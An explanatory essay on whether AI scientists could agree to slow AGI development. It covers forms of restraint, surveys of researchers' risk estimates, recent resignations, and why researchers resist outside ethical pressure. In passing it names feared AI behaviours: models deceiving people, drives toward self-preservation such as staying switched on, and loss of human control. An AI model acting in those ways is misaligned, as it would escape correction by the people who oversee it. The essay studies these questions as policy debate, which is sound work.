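# Can Scientists Worldwide Agree to Hold Back the Development of Artificial General Intelligence?

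## What would it mean for scientists to agree on restraint?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build it. During 2026, many of their scientists said publicly that AI is advancing faster than the means to control it, and some asked governments to help slow it down. No worldwide agreement to slow AI development exists.

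In this debate, restraint means any deliberate choice not to develop AI as fast or as far as one could. Restraint can take several forms, and scientists can agree on it in more than one sense.

### Basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary enough to matter for any agreement. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes to measure this with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

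In September 2026, after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia openly invoked the arrival of AGI, Axios reported. The psychological test is stricter. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems in a 2025 evaluation failed it because passing requires parity across the whole range of human abilities, and those systems had wide knowledge but very poor long-term memory. That result does not show how GPT-6 Astra would do. A treaty that simply forbade "AGI" would therefore leave its parties arguing over whether they had already broken it, so drafters often use a measurable quantity instead, such as training compute, the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model.

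Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier company builds such models.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. If the improved systems then do the same work faster, and the cycle repeats, the process is called recursive self-improvement, though people use this term loosely. *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". A few months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), applied the term to AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that it was starting to happen across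 the industry. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns the complete loop and the other its beginnings, but readers who see only one will get a different idea of how far along recursive self-improvement is, depending on which they read.

### Where capabilities stand in late 2026

AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic puts the horizon of its Claude models at about four minutes of software work in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, managed at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,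 Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and getting harder to measure. In September an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

Automated research has also advanced. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the main finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities are advancing at about twice their earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI is doing AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that the assessors found most informative.

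Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not be general. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations from METR's tests with company records of real internal work. At a success rate of 80%, he found the extrapolated task lengths 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a serious objection to using the charts to predict dates, but a much weaker one to the claim that models are improving quickly.

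### Forms of restraint

Four forms of restraint recur in the debate.

| Form | What it limits | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | The rate at which capabilities advance | As long as safety work lags behind | No single event: the limit loosens as safety work catches up |
| Pause, or moratorium | A defined kind of work, such as training models above a certain size | A set time, or until a condition holds | The date passes, or the condition comes true |
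| Red line | A particular use or behaviour of AI | Indefinitely | Normally nothing; crossing the line should trigger a strong response |
| Prohibition | Development of a whole class of system | No end date | Only the conditions stated in the ban |

Pacing restricts developers the least of these options. Amodei uses the term to mean that training and technical progress continue, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. These outsiders would be embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. A pause is stricter and has to be defined more precisely. Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

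Red lines would not necessarily slow AI development. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines them as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Its examples include the delegation of nuclear launch authority to an AI system and the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A company could respect both limits and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

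The best-known call for a prohibition came in October 2025 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of the call, which would stop development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that this was a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point about the intent, but a prohibition whose conditions nobody yet knows how to meet is in effect a ban for the time being. The wording also gives scientists an unusual role, since their consensus would be one of the two conditions for development to resume.

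A scientist who supports one form of restraint may oppose another. Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to back work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". A headline saying that scientists want to slow AI down can therefore be accurate but leave out most of what they disagree about.

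### What kind of consensus?

"Consensus" has at least three meanings here. In the weakest sense, most researchers in a field would give roughly the same answer to a factual question, such as whether AGI poses a severe risk, but would not be obliged to do anything about it.

A shared professional norm is an expectation about conduct that researchers hold one another to. Those who break it lose standing, collaborators or the chance to publish, even if no law forbids what they did.

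A binding agreement commits named parties to stated limits, sets consequences for breaking them, and gives each party some way to verify that the others are complying. Scientists as a body cannot make such an agreement, so the parties would have to be companies or governments.

A consensus statement can fall well short of a binding agreement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The participants held that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the red lines, and that developers and government funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These are proposed norms, and no company is obliged to spend that third on safety.

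The three also do not have to occur in order. Governments might sign an agreement for national security reasons while their scientists still disagreed about the facts.

### From belief to action

A researcher who changes course because of AGI has normally accepted five propositions:

1. AGI may come soon.
2. It carries severe risk.
3. Slowing down would lower that risk.
4. Enough others would slow down too.
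5. Therefore I should change my own work.

Whether the third proposition is true depends partly on what people would do with the extra time. Amodei thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people much. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. By 2026 he had concluded that an extra year or two, spent on models that do show these behaviours, could greatly reduce the risk. The third proposition also depends on the fourth. Anthropic points out that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up.

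Ilse, a hypothetical researcher, improves training methods at a frontier company. She expects AGI within five years and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10%. She believes the chance would fall to 5% if every frontier company took two years longer to build AGI. She therefore accepts the first three propositions with little hedging.

Then she considers resigning. Her company can replace her, but suppose her leaving delays its work by a week. That would delay the first dangerous system only if her company is in the lead, and then by a week at most, or less if a rival is close behind. She would give up her salary and whatever say she has in how the models are trained, and her replacement might care less about safety than she does. So she stays. Her reasoning is consistent and not especially selfish, and someone with the same beliefs at the rival company is reasoning the same way about her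 company.

Everyone in a profession could be in Ilse's position, convinced of the danger but not slowing down. Many would stop if they expected the others to stop too. Evidence about the risk does not create that expectation, which requires something closer to common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing and also knows that the others know it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary.

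Real researchers have split at the same point. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, unwilling to contribute to what he saw as a race to build systems that may be impossible to control. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed, believing that Anthropic "is trying its best", though it has no plan to align superintelligence. Someone can also accept the fifth proposition while rejecting the fourth, by holding that taking part in such work is wrong whatever anybody else does. Ilse's arithmetic can't be used to rebut that view because it counts only consequences.

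### Why scientists' agreement matters, and why it may not suffice

Companies and governments will decide how fast AI develops, but scientists have some influence over both, partly because their skills are scarce. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did this, the other companies "almost without fail" became much more interested in that practice. This is his own account of his strategy, not a measurement, but the mechanism is plausible and requires only a few recruits.

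Scientists also have influence because they are credible to governments. Much of the evidence about automated research is confidential, so officials depend on people who have seen it. That gives weight to a statement like *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. But the signers' ties to these companies also invite suspicion. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits.

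Scientists can also refuse to do the work, and a company would have trouble continuing if enough of them refused together. They may lose this power as AI does more of the research. Anthropic expects the human role to narrow at each step of development, with people moving from writing code to reviewing it and from running experiments to choosing them. Humans are still better than AI at choosing experiments. If that remains true, the power to refuse will be concentrated in a small group of senior researchers. Otherwise, a walkout will eventually do a company little harm.

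Even if scientists agreed on restraint, they would face obstacles outside their control. Some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, as Amodei acknowledges, and governments may not want to give it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Bessent was rejecting the fourth proposition on behalf of a state. American scientists could agree unanimously on the first three without answering his objection. To answer it, they would need some reason to believe that Chinese developers would slow down too.

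## What do AI researchers believe about the risk and the pace of development?

Bessent's objection was about what Chinese developers would do. The first three of the five propositions are about AI itself and what a slowdown would achieve. Several groups have asked AI researchers about these directly. The largest surveys were conducted in 2023 and 2024, before most of the advances that now prompt calls for restraint, though some of the papers reporting their results appeared much later.

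### The 2023 survey of 2,778 authors

The best-known figures come from an October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for taking part. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses (15%). The peer-reviewed version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025, which can make the data look newer than they are.

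The survey had four questions about catastrophe. In one, nearly every respondent judged the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers), including the chance that it would be extremely bad. Each also answered one of the other three, assigned at random, about human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human power.

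| What respondents estimated | Number answering | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extinction or similar because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave a figure of at least 10%, as Ilse, the hypothetical researcher, would have. The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures.

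About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more.

Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Respondents were to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This took the fourth proposition as given, so they did not have to worry that a rival would carry on while others slowed down. Even so, only about 35% chose a slower rate (4.8% "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower"), while 27% chose the current speed and 38% a faster one (22.8% "somewhat faster", 15.6% "much faster").

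### Objections to the method

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

The results give some support to the worry about wording. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median estimate was 10% in the group asked about loss of control and 5% in the group asked about AI advances in general. Naming a mechanism apparently made the outcome seem more probable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly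 six orders of magnitude between two ways of asking. Estimates were much lower when the graduates had seen example odds of other unlikely events. The 5% median is therefore decent evidence that most researchers did not dismiss the risk, but very weak evidence of how large the risk is.

Non-response is a separate problem, since 85% of those contacted did not take part. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one contributor considered what would happen if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest. Suppose 180 of 1,000 researchers would put the risk at 10% or more. If 30% of those 180 reply, and 10% of the other 820, the survey receives 54 worried responses and 82 unworried ones. The worried share would then be 40% among respondents, compared with 18% among all 1,000 researchers. A bias of that size would also push the reported median above the true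 one.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who led the survey, gives reasons to doubt that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the extinction questions. The most persuasive evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious motive to seek out a survey about extinction, and their median was also 5%. This rebuts the charge that people already very worried about AI produced the headline figure, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the questions.

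### Why only 3% name extinction first

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that seems to show the opposite. The paper is from March 2026, but its data are from June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 AI preprint authors and analysed 4,260 responses.

The team hand-sorted 3,718 written answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and classed 3.4% as existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). In the same survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

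The median estimate of 5% and the first-choice share of 3% are compatible because they measure different things. In 2023, respondents read a description of a catastrophe and estimated its probability, which may have led some to take seriously an outcome they rarely think about. In 2024, respondents named a single worry in their own words, so the 3% excludes any researcher who thought extinction was a real risk but worried more about something else.

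The 3% also depends on how the team divided its categories. A further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control, 2.0% the development of superintelligent or sentient systems, and 1.0% human disempowerment. Added to existential risk, these come to at most 10.4% (an answer could fall into up to three categories), about the same share as malicious use, so some nine in ten researchers have a different main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, and they criticise surveys that ask for probabilities because such surveys hide uncertainty and diversity. Their findings show that extinction is rarely researchers' main worry, but not that the other 97% think it improbable.

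No single worry dominates when experts choose from a list, either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of participants, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. If participants had picked at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Because the question stopped at 2030, experts who expect the worst dangers later had less reason to choose them.

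Both large surveys had low response rates, and the two teams calculate them differently. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4.3% of the people they invited, and AI Impacts uses roughly that figure when it compares the survey unfavourably with its own.

Coverage of Chinese researchers is even thinner, which is a serious gap when the question is worldwide agreement. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed only in English, and 8% of their respondents worked in China. In the 2023 survey, people with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who responded expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so a fuller sample might have shown more worry. But "Asia" covers many countries, and someone who studied in Beijing may now work in California. Neither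 survey is enough to establish what researchers inside China's leading AI companies think.

### Why experts disagree

Field (2025) investigated why experts disagree in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Only about ten came from AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship programme that funded the study.

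Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The survey defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and asked when "we" should build it. People with the tool view leaned towards "soon" or "as fast as possible". Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" from the four options, while industry respondents were more divided. Field found little consensus on this question within or between professional groups.

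Most respondents (77%) said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% said that people generally overstate such risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, and being "concerned" can evidently mean something quite mild.

Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. To test this, the survey asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it.) Those who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

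The link is weak, though, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Field also gave participants a short text, in some cases a warning by Stuart Russell, and then asked for their opinions again, but these had barely changed. A few minutes of reading is not much, but one would expect it to have had more effect if ignorance were the main obstacle.

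Researchers also disagree about whether current methods can lead to AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought they could, and safety researchers were noticeably more likely to think so than academics. O'Donovan and colleagues report that in a 2025 AAAI panel survey of 475 members, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In addition, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, though someone with that priority could still want AI to advance at almost any speed.

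### Has opinion moved?

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked in 2024 whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten respondents disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). This looks more cautious than the near-even split of 2023, but the wording could account for much of the difference. Someone content with the current speed might well reject "as quickly as possible", whereas the 2023 survey offered the current speed as an answer. Tech Brew also notes that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

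Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. None of the earlier surveys found a majority for restraint. But frontier development is narrower than AI progress as a whole, and university researchers may be more willing to support a slowdown at a few large companies than across the entire field. A single news report is also weak evidence that researchers' views have changed. Repeating the 2023 question with a similar sample would be the fairest test. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but had not released the results when it published its *FAQ*.

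In 2023, AI researchers' combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. Sceptics of AI risk who relied on AGI being far away now have a harder case to make, though those who think AI will remain a controllable tool may be unmoved.

Employees of AI companies have the closest view of recent progress, but they are the hardest to survey. About 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and both large surveys recruited people through their publications, which favours those who are free to publish. Some company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but a petition counts only those who agree with it, so it cannot show what share of their colleagues do. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers' views to become harder to find out as companies,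 which have incentives for secrecy, take over more of the field.

### Where agreement breaks

Researchers in 2023 disagreed about the first of the five propositions, that AGI may come soon, and their answers as a group were inconsistent. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of outperforming them in every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the gap of almost 70 years is hard to explain except as an effect of the wording. In Field's smaller sample, 42% thought AGI was too far away to worry about.

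The second proposition, that AGI carries severe risk, had wider support, at least as a reason for precaution. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, and 54% called the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people want) very important or among the most important problems in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

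Most respondents in 2023 accepted the first two propositions but not the third. They could take the risk seriously without seeing delay as an improvement, partly because many also expected great benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues describe another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI.

Believing that AGI is coming does not seem to make researchers favour restraint either. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents considered AGI inevitable. These researchers were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This is only a correlation, and "inevitable" does not mean "soon", but it gives reason to doubt that convincing researchers AGI is coming will be enough to make them want to postpone it.

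These questions about pace reveal almost nothing about whether researchers believe the fourth proposition, that enough others would slow down too. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume it, and Field's use of "we" treated the world's developers as a single body. Yet Ilse lacked this expectation. A survey could measure it by asking researchers what they would do if their rivals stopped, and whether they believe their rivals would stop.

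Evidence on the fifth, changing one's own work, is indirect. Two-thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents would hold AI's creators accountable for what their systems do, and a 2019 survey asked researchers about refusing military work, but neither shows who would give up a project because of AGI. Researchers might not listen to an outsider who asked them to do so. In 2023, about 55% of respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

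## Why do researchers resist outside calls to change their work on ethical grounds?

Most respondents in 2023 attributed public worry about AI to misunderstanding, so distrust of the critics is one obvious reason why researchers ignore them. Researchers have at least six other reasons, some of which are biases that a better messenger or a different incentive might overcome, while others are sound objections that hold until circumstances change.

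### Autonomy and the dislike of orders

Scientists have long held that they, not their funders or the public, should choose which problems to study. They have a good argument, because outsiders can seldom tell which work will prove useful. Governments that overrule scientists have also sometimes done great harm, as the Soviet Union did when it suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories.

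Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, contrasts people who build AI for intellectual reasons with people who build it to benefit society. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) treats the intellectual motive as the traditional one in computer science. People with this motive see solving a hard problem as worthwhile whatever the consequences, so they hear a request to stop as a request to give up knowledge.

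Autonomy is a weaker defence for work that puts other people at risk, and many AI researchers seem to accept this. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 authors from two leading AI conferences in 2019. Most favoured sharing research openly, but 59% also supported review before publication for work that might cause harm. Only 22% thought researchers must share the trained model every time. Researchers may object more to outsiders setting limits than to the limits themselves. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, for instance, were answering a call from colleagues.

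Psychologists call resentment of orders reactance. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people value a freedom more when they see it threatened, and may do the forbidden thing or disparage whoever forbade it. After Miami banned phosphate detergents in the early 1970s, shoppers there rated them more highly than shoppers in Tampa, where the detergents were still on sale. Studies of reactance mostly concern consumers, patients and students, so applying the theory to AI researchers is a guess, though a reasonable one because their profession prizes independence. Reactance is a bias, because the tone of a demand doesn't affect whether the demand is right.

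### Pay, career and identity

People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, a habit known as motivated reasoning. *Morally offensive scientific findings* (2026), which concerns people in general and not AI researchers, describes three ways people dismiss a finding that offends their convictions: they raise the standard of proof, doubt the finding's credibility, or deny that the inquiry is legitimate. An AI researcher who hears that her life's work endangers humanity could likewise demand proof that no forecast can supply, question the forecaster's credentials, or say that extinction is not a scientific subject.

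Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says he did something similar for years. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) recalls playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. His account is unusually frank, but it's hard to tell how much of his earlier view was bias and how much was honest error. Bengio also says ChatGPT showed that the field was much further along than he and many others had assumed, and it is reasonable to change one's mind on learning that.

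The financial stakes are large. Antonin (2026) points out in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his equity vested. The company was then preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

Self-interest may lead researchers to believe that their employer is the safest company to take the risk, even when they admit the danger. A researcher who believes this can admit a 10% chance of catastrophe and keep her job with a clear conscience. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a post that Nolan quotes, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." If money simply made people deny the danger, the best-paid staff should be the least worried. Marks's remark is only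 one insider's impression, though, and Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's resignation note, which says Anthropic's staff think that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk."

It is convenient for researchers to believe that their own company is more careful than its rivals, but they could be right, since one company probably is the most careful and its employees might know it. A fair test would be whether they would still think so if they worked for a rival. Critics of AI need to examine their own motives too, because someone who has built a career on warnings has reasons to keep finding the risk high.

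### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Coxon asked researchers at AI companies whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway". He told Time that many of his colleagues had done that, with "almost resignation", and were trying to make their own work as safe as possible even though they thought there was a decent chance of losing control. They already agreed with the warnings, so more warnings would not have changed what they did.

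Researchers who excuse their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway are often right about that. In February 2020 Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a popular system for recognising objects in images, announced that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Two months later, other researchers released the next version of YOLO.

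Refusing could still make a difference. Ilse estimates that a two-year delay across the industry would halve a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the benefit is proportional to the delay, a one-week delay would cut the risk by about 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. If her resignation caused that delay but a close rival wiped out nine-tenths of it, the reduction would be one chance in 20,000, which is small but not negligible when the outcome is a global catastrophe. But a less careful replacement could easily do as much harm. Ilse therefore doesn't know whether resigning would help or hurt, but she can't conclude that it would have no effect.

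The argument that someone else would do the work anyway also faces a moral objection. If a willing replacement were enough to excuse someone, it would excuse taking any job with other applicants, including jobs that almost everyone considers wrong. People who reason this way tend to apply the argument only to work they already do. They may have good reason to expect that they would be replaced, but that is not enough to justify doing the work. Companies and states reason the same way about their rivals, though for them it is more a strategic problem than an excuse.

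### Ethics as somebody else's job

Researchers often regard the social effects of their work as a matter for ethicists, regulators or whoever builds the final product, and the institutions around them encourage this. At American universities, institutional review boards approve research on human subjects, but federal rules direct them not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that a project that trains a model on existing data may therefore face no ethical review. They add that computing has no widely used professional review like that in law and medicine, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for ethics within organisations.

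This division of labour makes sense for some research. Someone who proves a theorem about learning algorithms knows little about where people will use it, and may be no better at guessing than a well-informed journalist. The division works badly at frontier companies, because outsiders can't see the work they would need to assess.

Many researchers also do not know how to anticipate harm. University ethics courses cover surveillance, inequality and the law, but Bernstein and colleagues note that such material rarely comes up in machine learning courses. In *"That's important, but..."* (2023), Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists from several subfields about the unintended consequences of their research. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider these consequences, but rarely did so. The main obstacles were the lack of any formal process or strategy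 and an academic culture that rewards fast progress and publication. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but these obstacles can explain why researchers neglect consequences without assuming bad faith, and training and time could help.

### Doubts about the critics

Whether researchers listen also depends on who is asking them to change. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various bodies to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal). Scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored above 2, the European Union 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public. Researchers would therefore probably listen more readily to an appeal from a scientific society than to the same appeal from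 a defence ministry.

Some researchers and entrepreneurs distrust the motives behind calls for restraint. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an opinion piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the campaigns behind state laws to limit AI "propaganda" and supports federal rules that would override such laws. Bengio's letter could draw similar suspicion because it asks researchers to leave frontier companies and adds that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, needs people like them.

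A critic's motives matter when the critic asks to be believed on trust, for example about a confidential incident, but not when anyone can check the steps of the argument. Doubts about a critic's competence should be treated in much the same way. Thomas Dietterich's complaint about the 2023 survey was a good reason for scepticism because he identified a problem with the questions, whereas a researcher who dismisses a critic merely for never having trained a model has not identified a mistake.

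### Baum's case against relying on rules

The central claim of *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) is that pressure from outside the research community may provoke these reactions within it. Baum divides the ways of promoting beneficial AI into extrinsic and intrinsic measures. Extrinsic measures act on researchers whether or not they agree, either through constraints, which require or forbid certain designs, or through incentives, which reward or penalise them. Intrinsic measures make researchers want to build beneficial AI.

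Extrinsic measures generally assume that researchers do not want to do what the rule asks, so somebody has to check for compliance and punish violations. But researchers also react to the rule itself, and their reaction can decide whether it works. Baum notes that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed although the authorities rarely enforce them. But a constitutional amendment against burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against censorship. The corresponding danger in AI, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises it, is that researchers will look for ways around regulations.

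Incentives can meet resistance too. Baum notes that American environmentalists proposed taxes on pollution partly because industry disliked outright limits, and that industry largely avoided the taxes as well. If AI caused a catastrophe, no fine imposed afterward could make up for the damage, and in the extreme case nobody would survive to collect it.

Baum therefore recommends working on motives directly, by cultivating social norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, framing messages attractively and attaching a stigma to harmful AI. Everitt and colleagues list more specific suggestions:

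- Bring in allies that want safe AI and that researchers want to please, such as car manufacturers and the military, which offer funding and research opportunities.
- Stop describing AGI as a race, since a race implies a winner, and a hurried one is likely to produce a very unsafe AGI.
- Treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, and assure them that a focus on safety does not threaten their jobs.
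- Get researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, then remind them when they fall short, so that the discomfort of inconsistency changes what they want.

*Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, a more recent appeal of this kind, urges scientists and engineers to steer AI towards good uses rather than resign themselves to harm.

Intrinsic measures will probably last longer, since someone who wants to build safe AI will keep trying when no inspector is present. That matters in a field where so much work is secret. But Baum's evidence comes mostly from other fields, because there was little research on AI researchers. The flag example is a common belief about what would happen, not something anyone observed. Baum argues only that intrinsic measures are "at least as important" as extrinsic ones and can determine whether extrinsic ones succeed. He does not suggest doing without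 rules.

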